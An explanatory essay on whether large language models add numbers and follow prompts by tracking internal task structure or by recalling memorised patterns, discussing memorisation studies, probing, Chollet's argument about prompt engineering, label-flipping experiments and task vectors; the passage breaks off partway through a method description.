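# Do large language models follow internal structure or recall memorised patterns, and can prompting tell?

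## What it means to follow a structure or to recall a pattern

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use networks of this kind. They answer questions, write programs and do arithmetic, and researchers disagree about how. Some think a network comes to represent the task structure, meaning the variables and rules that determine the correct answer, and uses it to produce answers. Others think the network retrieves patterns stored in training, and has stored enough of them to look as if it understands.

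Adding two numbers is a good test case because the task structure is simple, the answer is easy to check, and nobody has written down every possible sum. To add 36 and 59, a schoolchild adds the units to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1 and adds it to the tens to get 95. Current models routinely get sums of this size right, but a correct answer alone reveals little about how a model reached it.

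### Prediction, prompts and worked examples

The prompt is the whole text that the model starts from: instructions, examples and the question itself. Write p for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of a continuation. The probability of the continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model may answer a short sum with a single prediction. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, so its entire answer to "36 + 59 =" is one token. Nobody programs a rule for carrying into such a network. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that models learn their own strategies from data and that developers do not understand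 most of these strategies, which leaves open whether a model is following a structure or recalling a pattern.

Few-shot prompting means including worked examples in a prompt. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), a study of addition in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, used prompts that give 15 + 85 = 100 and 65 + 12 = 77, then leave 43 + 90 = for the model to complete. The term became standard with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt typically has between 10 and 100. The examples don't change the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, yet GPT-3 got 4.0% of four-digit additions right with no examples, 14.0% with one, and 25.5% in the few-shot setting. Brown and colleagues deliberately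 left open whether the examples teach the model a task or only help it recognise one it learned in training.

Writing out the working can help too. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so in a single pass it cannot continue for as many steps as a hard problem may need, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. If it writes intermediate results into the text, later predictions can use them, and the number of steps can grow with the problem. This hardly matters for 36 + 59, but it may when adding two fifty-digit numbers, because a carry can pass through every column.

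A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out such steps before it answers; OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe the usual training method as extra training on selected worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to answers that a program could verify. Reasoning models do not settle the dispute, because a written step such as "carry the 1" may itself be recalled.

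### Three things that "memorised" can mean

People who say that a model has memorised something may mean that it has stored a text, a template with slots, or a procedure that works only on familiar inputs. Distinguishing these is useful because they fail in different cases.

The clearest case of recall is a text the model has stored. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, prompted with only the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, reproduced nearly the whole book verbatim. Chance cannot explain this, because even if every correct token had a 90% probability, a model would reproduce a 50-token passage verbatim only about once in 200 attempts.

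If a model recalls "36 + 59 = 95" as it would a passage from a book, the string occurred in its training text and the model completes it from the beginning given in the prompt. GPT-3 seems to have done something like this with a more famous sum. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly gave 99999999 as the answer to 12345678 + 87654321. When the researchers dropped the final 1 from the second number, GPT-3 still gave 99999999, although the right answer is 21111110. They guessed that the first sum is common on the internet and the other is not.

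However, memorised text cannot account for most of GPT-3's arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions, of which the model solved about 80%, and found 17. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it would have missed others, such as a total at the foot of an invoice, but these are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The model also often failed to carry a 1, which would be an odd error if it were recalling stored answers.

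A model may also reproduce a training text only because the text is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compare the probability of training passages with that of similar passages the model cannot have seen. With ten-token endings from Wikipedia, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced the unseen ones about 24% as often as the seen ones. They also tested a method that searches for an odd prompt that makes a model produce a target sentence. It worked both on a well-known saying of the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and on a remark a basketball player made in 2026, long after the tested model's training had ended. So finding a successful prompt after a long search does not prove that the model had memorised the answer. A high probability for 95 does not prove it either, because any model that can add will give 95 a high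 probability whether or not it ever saw that sum.

A stored template keeps the frame of a text and leaves gaps. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) calls filling these gaps "reconstruction", by analogy with a person who remembers the general pattern of a passage and fills in the rest. Suppose a prompt reads, "Anna has 36 apples, and Ben gives her 59 more." A template for such stories accepts any names and any two numbers, and matches the word "more" to addition, though the sum must still be calculated some other way. Now suppose the prompt reads, "Anna has 36 apples, 59 fewer than Ben. How many does Ben have?" The answer is again 95, but a template that matches "fewer" to subtraction gets it wrong. Shaib (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found a related failure in real models. They had learned to associate particular grammatical patterns with particular subject areas, and the association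 sometimes overrode the meaning of the prompt. The effect appeared in GPT-4o as well as in smaller open models.

A model that follows a narrow procedure does calculate, but only on the kind of input it is used to. An unfamiliar input would be 36 + 59 in base 11, where the rule is the same as in base ten except that a carry happens at eleven. The units make fifteen, which is one eleven and four, so the answer is 94. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested for this with two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, and checked separately that the model could count in each base. Even in base ten, early models were more accurate with numbers that appeared more often in training text, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023).

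The difference between a narrow procedure and real structure is a matter of degree, and I doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between them. Many adults who add well in base 10 would struggle in base 11. A reasonable way to describe the difference is by whether the procedure works for the whole task or only for the kinds of cases that were common in training.

Part of the disagreement is also about definitions. Nwadike and colleagues use "memorization" only for near-exact reproduction that fails when the wording changes slightly. They use "comprehension" for associations that survive a paraphrase but involve no step-by-step search, which would include much of what other writers dismiss as pattern matching. In their account, the same question can fall into different categories depending on how many similar ones the model has seen. A model that has seen three school maths problems may have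 to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 it may need only a familiar association to answer the next one.

### Three tests for internal structure

Internal structure is a state inside the model that tracks the task's variables and causes the answer, and that the model reuses across wordings and contents. In 36 + 59, the variable to look for is the carry, which is 1 here but would be 0 in 31 + 52. The carry appears nowhere in the prompt.

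To test whether a model tracks a variable, researchers train a simple classifier, or probe, to read that variable from the network's internal activity. The finding must not be trivial, a condition that *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) includes in its definition. The paper illustrates the definition with a robot vacuum cleaner that receives camera images but whose controller works from a simplified position on a floor plan. By the same standard, finding the carry inside a model is more informative than finding "36", because "36" was already in the prompt and the carry was not.

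Even then, a probe's results can mislead. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) used the internal activity of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to separate reasoning questions from factual-recall questions almost perfectly. But a classifier that used only the questions' vocabulary was right 96% of the time, so the probe may have been detecting the difference between maths words and trivia words.

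Unlike a stored text, an internal structure can be reused across problems. If a model has an internal state for the carry in addition, the same state should appear for "36 + 59", "thirty-six plus fifty-nine", a word problem about Anna's apples and a column of prices. Not every definition of representation requires this reuse. The philosopher Harding's criteria, for example, determine whether a system represents something for one particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses these criteria and objects that tying representation to a task makes the account less general. The objection seems right here, because a state that worked for only one wording would be hard to distinguish from a template.

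The remaining test is intervention, which means changing the model's internal state while keeping the prompt the same and checking how the answer changes. Harding requires that the system use the information to perform its task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has a similar condition, tested by pushing the model's internal activity towards "false" and checking whether its answers get worse. For addition, the prediction is exact, since switching the carry from 1 to 0 should lower the answer to 36 + 59 from 95 to 85. Any other change in the answer is much weaker evidence that the model uses the carry, because random damage to a network also changes answers.

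### Competence and performance

Competence is a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success on a task under ideal conditions. Performance is how closely its behaviour meets that standard on a given occasion.

These definitions come from Millière and Rathkopf, who adapt a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew for human speakers. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or have competence but fail to show it because of panic. A giant table of memorised sums would lack competence, however high its score, because it could not answer a sum outside the table. GPT-3's four-digit addition looks more like the case of the panicking student. If worked examples raise its score from 4.0% to 25.5% without changing the weights, the lower score understated what the model could do with those weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format,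 context length and restrictions on the output among the factors that can hide a capacity in this way.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes looking for competence in the probabilities a model assigns and treating its replies to prompts as performance. For example, one would compare the probabilities of 95 and 85 after "36 + 59 =" and ignore what the model writes when asked to explain addition. This removes some noise, but the prompt still matters because those probabilities also depend on the preceding text.

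### Why one model may do both

Arguments that models follow structure have often started from arithmetic. Brown and colleagues took the forgotten carries as a sign that GPT-3 was attempting the computation. Millière and Rathkopf argue more generally that a robust method counts as competence even if no human would add that way. On the other side, the essay *LLMs aren't world models* (2025) describes a chess game in which a model answered sensibly at first but, around move 10, tried to move a knight that was not on the board. Its author had deliberately played weak, unusual moves, and concluded that good answers come from questions phrased like those in the training data. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly describes a model as a store of small programs from which a prompt retrieves one.

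A network can both recall patterns and follow structure, because training strengthens whatever improves prediction. For a string repeated many times, that can be storage, while for a sum that appears once it has to be something more general. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), a useful model should do both, recalling facts exactly and composing sentences that nobody has written before. The two can also interfere with each other. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments on small networks trained to add numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock. A network could already contain a general method and still fail on new sums, because previously memorised answers interfered until further training removed them.

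A single answer can combine structure and recall. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models they studied add using many small rules of thumb, each favouring certain answers, rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer of 95 for 36 + 59 to a rough estimate of the total combined with a stored entry for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. School addition is similar, since a child follows a procedure for carrying but knows by heart that 6 and 9 make 15.

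## The argument that a model with real structure would be easy to prompt

People often try several wordings before a language model gives them a good result, a practice called prompt engineering. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, thinks the need for it shows that models fetch stored patterns and do not understand what users ask. If he is right, prompting could test for structure without access to the inside of the network. Such a test would be useful if a single answer can mix structure with recall.

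### A store of programs

Chollet's *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, an essay from October 2023, starts with word2vec, a system that Google researchers built in 2013. It turned each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and placed words that often occur together near each other. The vectors turned out to support a kind of arithmetic that nobody had trained the system to do. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen".

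Word2vec had a vector that made nouns female. Chollet thinks large language models contain the same sort of thing on a much larger scale, including functions as complicated as "write this in the style of Shakespeare". He calls these functions vector programs and thinks a model holds millions of them. In his view, a prompt works like a database query. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the instruction is a key that picks out a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are the program's inputs.

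This database is continuous, unlike an ordinary one. Any two programs have others between them that blend the two, and a slightly different prompt fetches a slightly different program. A user could word the request in thousands of ways and has no reason to expect the first attempt to fetch the best program. Chollet compares prompt engineering to trying different keywords in a Google search. If models understood their users, he writes, "there would be no need for this search process", because a prompt conveys the same amount of information about the task whether it contains "rewrite" or "rephrase", and whether or not it begins with "think step by step".

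He adds that the database is only a mental model and that readers should consider others. But he repeats the argument almost word for word in his 2025 textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, where he also asks how well a model can understand something if simple rewordings break its understanding.

### Chollet on reasoning models

Chollet changed part of his view when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 appeared. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on a set of ARC-AGI puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored 5%. In the same post, Chollet still held that ordinary language models "memorize, fetch, apply", but he wrote that o3 fixes their inability to recombine what they know. He guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning, each of which amounts to a new program in plain English. He acknowledged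 that this was speculation, since OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked.

By 2026 Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation credited reasoning models with some real ability to handle novelty. They argued in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that this ability remains tied to fields that the model knows well and in which software can check answers exactly. Some of Chollet's claims about novel puzzles have quickly become outdated. The textbook calls efficient, human-like reasoning of the kind ARC-AGI-2 tests "far from solved", but by December 2026 a system using an open model and no internet access had scored 87.22 on that benchmark's public leaderboard (Frieder, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, 2026).

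The argument from prompting is a separate matter, and a model's puzzle scores do not settle it.

### The argument as premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A system that understands a request does equally well with any wording that conveys the same information.
2. "Rewrite" and "rephrase" convey the same information about the task, and "think step by step" adds none.
3. Models do better with some of these wordings than with others, so users have to search for a good one.
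4. Therefore models do not understand requests. They fetch whichever stored program the prompt points to.

If the premises are true, models do not understand requests, but it does not follow that they fetch stored programs, because a system could misunderstand a request for some other reason. I think the safest premise is that wording matters, since the argument needs only some real cases and the size of the effect can vary. The claims about information and about what understanding requires are weaker.

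Chollet gives "Lyrically rephrase this text in the style of x" as an alternative to "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare". A human poet would probably respond to these differently, because the second prompt, the one with "rephrase", adds "lyrically" and does not mention a poem. The textbook has a similar pair of prompts that are close in meaning but are different requests. One is a question about how to sort a list in Python, and the other is a request for an explanation of list sorting.

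Wording may also carry more information for a language model than for a colleague, who usually knows what the request is for. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, point out that GPT-3's predictions cover all the ways any person might continue a text. A prompt therefore has to fit the continuation the user wants and rule out the others. On this view, much of prompt engineering is supplying context that a human listener would already have.

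This defence works better for poems than for arithmetic. "What is 36 plus 59?" and "Add 36 and 59" ask for the same number, and 85 is not a reasonable answer to either in any context. Chollet's argument is much stronger if it is limited to tasks like addition, where the structure of the task determines the answer.

### Why "think step by step" helps

Chollet is right that "think step by step" adds no information about the problem. It can still help a system that understands the problem, because writing out steps gives the system more computation before it answers. Similarly, even people who understand long multiplication do better with paper than without it.

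Chollet could reply that a person who understood the problem would work it out on paper without being told. That is a fair point about what a model does by default. But an ordinary language model imitates text, and plenty of text answers a question without showing any working. A model that fails to write out the steps has not learned when to use a method, but it may still have the method. Reasoning models write out steps without being told, so the instruction should matter less for them.

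So the premise that equal information should produce equal performance is false as it stands. It would have to require equal computation as well, and "think step by step" would then no longer be an example of what Chollet needs.

### Finding the task and doing it

A model can also fail because it has misidentified the task, even if it would have done the right task well. Let r(p) be the probability that the model takes prompt p as a request for the intended task, and let c be the probability that it then answers correctly. Ignoring lucky answers from the wrong task,

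accuracy = r(p) × c

Suppose c is 0.95 whatever the wording, but r is 0.6 for one prompt and 0.9 for another. Accuracy will be 57% with the first prompt and 85.5% with the second, although the model is equally good at the task in both cases.

Reynolds and McDonell argued that something like this was happening in GPT-3. They thought that worked examples mostly helped the model locate a task it had already learned, which Brown and colleagues had left as an open question. They tested this on translation from French to English, because a handful of sentence pairs is not enough to learn French from.

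Their simplest prompt was "French:" and the French sentence, followed on the next line by "English:". Another described a "masterful French translator" who "flawlessly translates the phrase". They compared these with OpenAI's format on two smaller versions of GPT-3, Babbage and Curie. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure how closely the wording of a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

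| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Colon format, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Colon format, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Colon format, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With no examples, the colon format raised Curie's score from 18.7 to 33.3. Two language names and some punctuation cannot have taught Curie any French, so the lower score must have understated what it could do. Adding one example to the colon format lowered the score. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that GPT-3 was treating the example as an earlier part of the same story.

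Examples may still teach a model something. The test covered only one task, and OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples, 36.4 and 38.3, are higher than any in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not fit 64 examples into their test. When they tried to repeat OpenAI's one-example results, their scores were also well below the published figures, for reasons they could not identify.

They write that a prompt calls functions the model has already learned, and Chollet writes that it fetches programs, so both think that prompting locates something already in the model. The dispute about structure is over what the prompt locates, and the difficulty of locating it is poor evidence about that. A procedure for addition that handles every carry correctly might be hard to trigger, while almost any mention of two numbers might trigger a table of memorised sums.

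Chollet separates these two problems in his textbook. He writes that even a user who knows exactly how to address a program may find that it works for some inputs and fails for others, as with addition. This is a much better argument against structure than the one about prompts, and it does not depend on wording.

### What a failure can show

An early user of GPT-3 summed up the opposing view in 2020 by saying that sampling (getting the model to generate text) can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A run of good translations shows that a model can translate, but a run of bad ones may be due to a bad prompt, too few examples or unlucky random choices of tokens. The user compared this to testing a child's IQ, since a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly do brilliantly by accident.

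Some recent failures turned out to be weak evidence about a model's ability. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games that come without instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on them at first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the company turned on two settings, one that retained the model's earlier reasoning and one that condensed long histories. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

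ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger gap for a later model. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the testing software preserved its reasoning between requests. These changes gave the models more to work with, so they are more like adding "think step by step" than swapping "rewrite" for "rephrase". Still, they show that it is risky to treat a low score as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

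The maxim has a problem of its own, which is that it can protect a model from any negative result. Someone can always say that the right prompt is still out there. It also makes success too easy to find if the search is long enough. Suppose a model guesses at random on ten yes-or-no questions, and a researcher tries 1,000 prompts that each produce a fresh set of guesses. The chance that at least one prompt gets all ten right is

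1 − (1 − 1/2¹⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62%

The researcher would then have a prompt that seems to reveal hidden knowledge in a model that has none. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another. A model that has the ability should keep most of its score on the new questions, while one that was only guessing will fall back to about five out of ten.

### A large store could also be easy to steer

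If a model did well with any clear wording, that would be little or no evidence of structure on Chollet's own picture. A model that only recalled memorised patterns could do the same if each pattern were linked to enough wordings, just as a phrasebook containing no grammar would be very easy to use if its index listed every way of asking for the station.

The continuous database should be fairly easy to steer. Chollet writes that a slightly different prompt points to a very similar location and fetches a program that behaves almost the same way. Yet the textbook also says that models are extremely sensitive to small changes in their prompts. Both claims can be true, because when two answers such as 95 and 85 are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in probabilities can change which one the model gives. But near ties should become rarer as the database covers more wordings of more problems,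 so if models work by retrieval, prompting should get easier once the database is large enough.

The search can also happen without the user seeing it. In 2023, Chollet expected software to take over prompt engineering so that users would not notice it, as The Decoder reported in *Prompt engineering in LLMs is finding the right vector program*. He later described o3 as a model that itself searches for a program. Users of such a system would no longer need to hunt for wordings, but Chollet could still deny that the system understood anything.

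A model can also do well for the wrong reasons. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) makes this point about reasoning models that beat people on ARC puzzles. Their accuracy doesn't show whether they use the concepts the puzzles were meant to test or some accidental regularity that gives the same answers.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

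Webson and Pavlick (2021) ran the best-known experiment on whether models understand their prompts. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, they changed the meaning of the instruction and found that performance often stayed the same, which is almost the opposite of the problem Chollet raised.

Their main task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates for it before the evaluation, so that they could not choose templates based on the results. Some gave a proper instruction, such as "Are we justified in saying that…?" Others gave a misleading one, such as asking whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as that stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds. Null templates added no text.

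Webson and Pavlick then compared how quickly models learned the task under each kind of template. The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Most trained on 4 to 256 examples, while GPT-3 had 16 in its prompt. The models did as well with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions. Misleading templates hurt only some models, and models usually did much worse with null templates, so they were not simply ignoring the added text.

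Similar results appeared when the prompt contained no examples. T0++, a model with extra training on following instructions, scored 78% both when the prompt asked "Are we justified in saying…?" and when it asked "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the second prompt would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

The choice of answer words mattered far more than the meaning of the instruction. When Webson and Pavlick reversed the labels, so that ALBERT had to answer "no" if the second sentence followed and "yes" if it did not, its median accuracy after 32 examples fell by 22.2 percentage points. T0 learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a correct instruction that required "cat" and "dog".

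These are old models, and the conclusion also relied on a guess about people. Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% when the only "instruction" was a remark that inflections are annoying and that it's lucky Middle English lost most of them. Two years later, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) reported that people given the same remark scored 79%.

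The follow-up used 22 prompts and 194 test items, and collected 597 responses from online workers. Each worker saw one test item before any others, so nobody could learn the task from earlier questions. For the misleading prompts, the researchers chose items where following the instruction gave the opposite answer to judging whether the sentence followed from the passage. One passage said that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. Workers had to say whether the passage shared many words with "A female rabbit is called a buck". The correct answer is yes, but the sentence does not follow from the passage.

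People and models behaved much alike when the instruction was irrelevant. On the Middle English prompt, GPT-4 scored 75% and T0++ scored 83%. Apparently, people who see two sentences and a yes-or-no choice tend to guess that they should judge whether one follows from the other. The items were deliberately easy, so the 79% is not directly comparable with the 72% from the earlier study, but it undermines the idea that success with an irrelevant prompt is a sign of not understanding.

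People and most of the models did respond differently to misleading instructions. People generally did what the prompt asked, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to judge whether one sentence implied the other anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its responses varied a lot between prompts. When one prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, but GPT-4 always judged whether one implied the other.

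T0++ would look robust in a test that only swapped one good instruction for another, partly because it was too insensitive to what the instruction meant. A fair test of whether a model understands instructions therefore has to check that the answer stays the same when only the wording changes, and that it changes when the prompt asks for something else. Passing would show only that the model can identify which task the user wants. It could recognise every request to add 36 and 59, and avoid adding when asked to subtract, and still get 95 from a memorised table.

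## How a prompt selects a task inside the model

Splitting accuracy into finding the task and doing it, r(p) × c, leaves out the answers a model would give if it took the prompt to mean something else. A more complete formula counts those too:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | task, question)

The sum runs over every task the prompt could specify. The first factor is the probability of a task given the prompt, and the second is the probability of the answer given that task. This simplifies a formula from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their formula integrates over "concepts" rather than summing over tasks, and its second factor depends on the whole prompt, not just the question.

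### How an ambiguous example can halve accuracy

Suppose a prompt has "2, 2 → 4" on one line and "36, 59 →" on the next. The example fits addition, but it also fits multiplication and raising to a power, because 2 + 2, 2 × 2 and 2² all equal 4. Say that a model faced with two numbers and an arrow starts with a probability of 0.5 for addition, 0.4 for multiplication and 0.1 for powers, and that it carries out each operation correctly 96% of the time. The three tasks explain the example equally well, so their probabilities stay the same. Ignoring lucky slips,

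P(95) = 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48

Now change the example to "3, 5 → 8". Multiplication would give 15 and the power would give 243. If each of these has a 1% chance of producing an 8 by mistake, Bayes' rule, which reweights each task by how well it explains the example, gives

P(addition | prompt) = (0.5 × 0.96) / (0.5 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99

and the probability of 95 rises to about 0.95. So the ambiguous example halves the model's accuracy, although its procedure for adding is exactly as good in both cases. A tester who saw only the score of 48% might decide that the model could not add. The wrong answers would be more informative, because about three-quarters of them would be 2,124, which is 36 × 59.

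A memorised table of sums that was 96% correct would give the same numbers. Some failures, such as a bias towards a common answer whatever the question, belong to the second factor instead.

### Why predicting text might involve inferring a task

Xie and colleagues wanted to explain why a network trained only to predict text can use examples in a prompt. They assumed that a hidden concept runs through every training document. A short biography, for instance, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that identifies the text as a biography will predict the next word better. The examples in a few-shot prompt also share a concept. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that has inferred this concept will continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

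Such a prompt is unusual text, since real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". These jumps act as noise. Xie and colleagues studied a simplified setting in which each document comes from one of a family of hidden Markov models (statistical models in which an unseen state changes step by step and produces the words). They proved that the model's predictions still approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than the jumps obscure.

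The core of the proof is that each example multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by a factor that measures how well the wrong concept explains the example compared with the right one. After n examples, the relative weight is roughly exp(n × r), where r is the average logarithm of these factors. If r is negative, the weight shrinks exponentially. In the arithmetic prompt, "3, 5 → 8" makes multiplication 96 times less likely relative to addition. A second, equally clear example would make it 9,216 times less likely in total.

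The researchers also trained small networks on artificial text built from five concepts. More examples and longer examples both raised accuracy. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings, the networks did better with no examples than with a few. Reynolds and McDonell had similarly found that one example lowered Curie's translation score. So a model can be sensitive to trivial features of a prompt even when the theory describes it as inferring a task.

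The networks failed when the examples came from a concept that was absent from training. This fits Chollet's view, because it suggests that a prompt can only select something the model already has. Larger models seem less limited. A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog, drawing on work by Xie and colleagues, describes an invented task that matched sports with animals and vegetables with sports. GPT-3 learned it almost perfectly from examples. The post suggests that a concept may have several parts, so a model can combine a familiar operation, such as swapping labels, with words that were never used that way in its training data. If so, this is a modest case of the recombination that Chollet thought ordinary language models lacked, though one artificial task is weak evidence.

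The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, which no real model has. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), later researchers relaxed several of the original assumptions. One result in the survey limits the error to log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture that generates the text and τ is the length of the context. This limit halves when the prompt doubles in length, and it grows slowly as N increases.

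### Examples with random or reversed labels

If examples mainly help a model pick a task it already knows, they might work even when their labels are wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 12 models, from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to GPT-3, using 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They normally put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative".

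Random labels would ruin a classifier trained from scratch, but they lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all of these models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Because some random labels are correct by chance, the researchers also tried labels that were always wrong. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, still kept 97% of the benefit of having examples on multiple-choice questions. It lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no examples.

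Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. The Stanford post interprets all these results through the Bayesian account, in which the kind of sentence, the set of labels and the layout are all evidence about the task. A page of film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" suggests sentiment analysis even if half the marks are wrong.

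But the labels can still affect a model's answers. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed every label in the examples and scored the answers against the true labels. On questions with two possible answers, a model that followed the examples would score well below 50%. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' scores hardly changed, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about the level of guessing. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that reversed labels usually made LLaMa and Falcon models perform significantly worse too.

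The same Bayesian reasoner could ignore random labels and follow reversed ones. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.999 for ordinary sentiment analysis and 0.001 for a reversed version, and that each version would produce its own label 90% of the time. Eight correct and eight incorrect labels cancel out, leaving the ordinary task at 0.999. Each reversed label multiplies the odds of the reversed task by nine, so sixteen multiply them by 9¹⁶, or nearly two quadrillion. The large models behaved a little like this reasoner. The small ones either treated the reversed task as practically impossible or made little use of how sentences and labels were paired.

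Extra training on instructions made models less likely to abandon the usual meanings of labels when examples contradicted them. With all the example labels reversed, Google's PaLM scored as low as 31% against the original labels, whereas Flan-PaLM, its instruction-trained version, never scored below chance. Yet when Wei and colleagues used meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. The training had improved the model's ability to learn a new rule from examples, but had increased its reliance on the usual meanings of words even more.

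These models are all several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The experiments still matter for Chollet's argument because they show that a model can succeed when the prompt misdescribes the task and fail when the prompt describes it clearly.

### How researchers extract a function vector

So far P(task | prompt) has described only behaviour. If it corresponds to something inside the model, there should be an internal state that encodes the task without encoding the answer to any particular question.

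A transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its hidden state, and components called attention heads move information between tokens' positions. The hidden state at the last token of a few-shot prompt has to contain enough information to predict the answer.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, introduced a simple way to look for the task inside the model. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how a researcher takes a prompt with examples such as "hot → cold", copies the hidden state at the last arrow, and inserts this "task vector" into a run of the model on a new question with no examples. Because the copied state comes from a prompt about other words, it cannot contain the new answer. *Task Vectors in In-Context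 Learning* (2025) counts the vector as successful if it brings the model's accuracy close to the level reached with examples and above the level reached without them.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the particular heads that carry the task. Their method has five steps, which antonyms can illustrate:

1. Write many few-shot prompts for antonyms and keep those that the model completes correctly. Record each attention head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts. The average keeps what the prompts have in common and mostly washes out the individual words.
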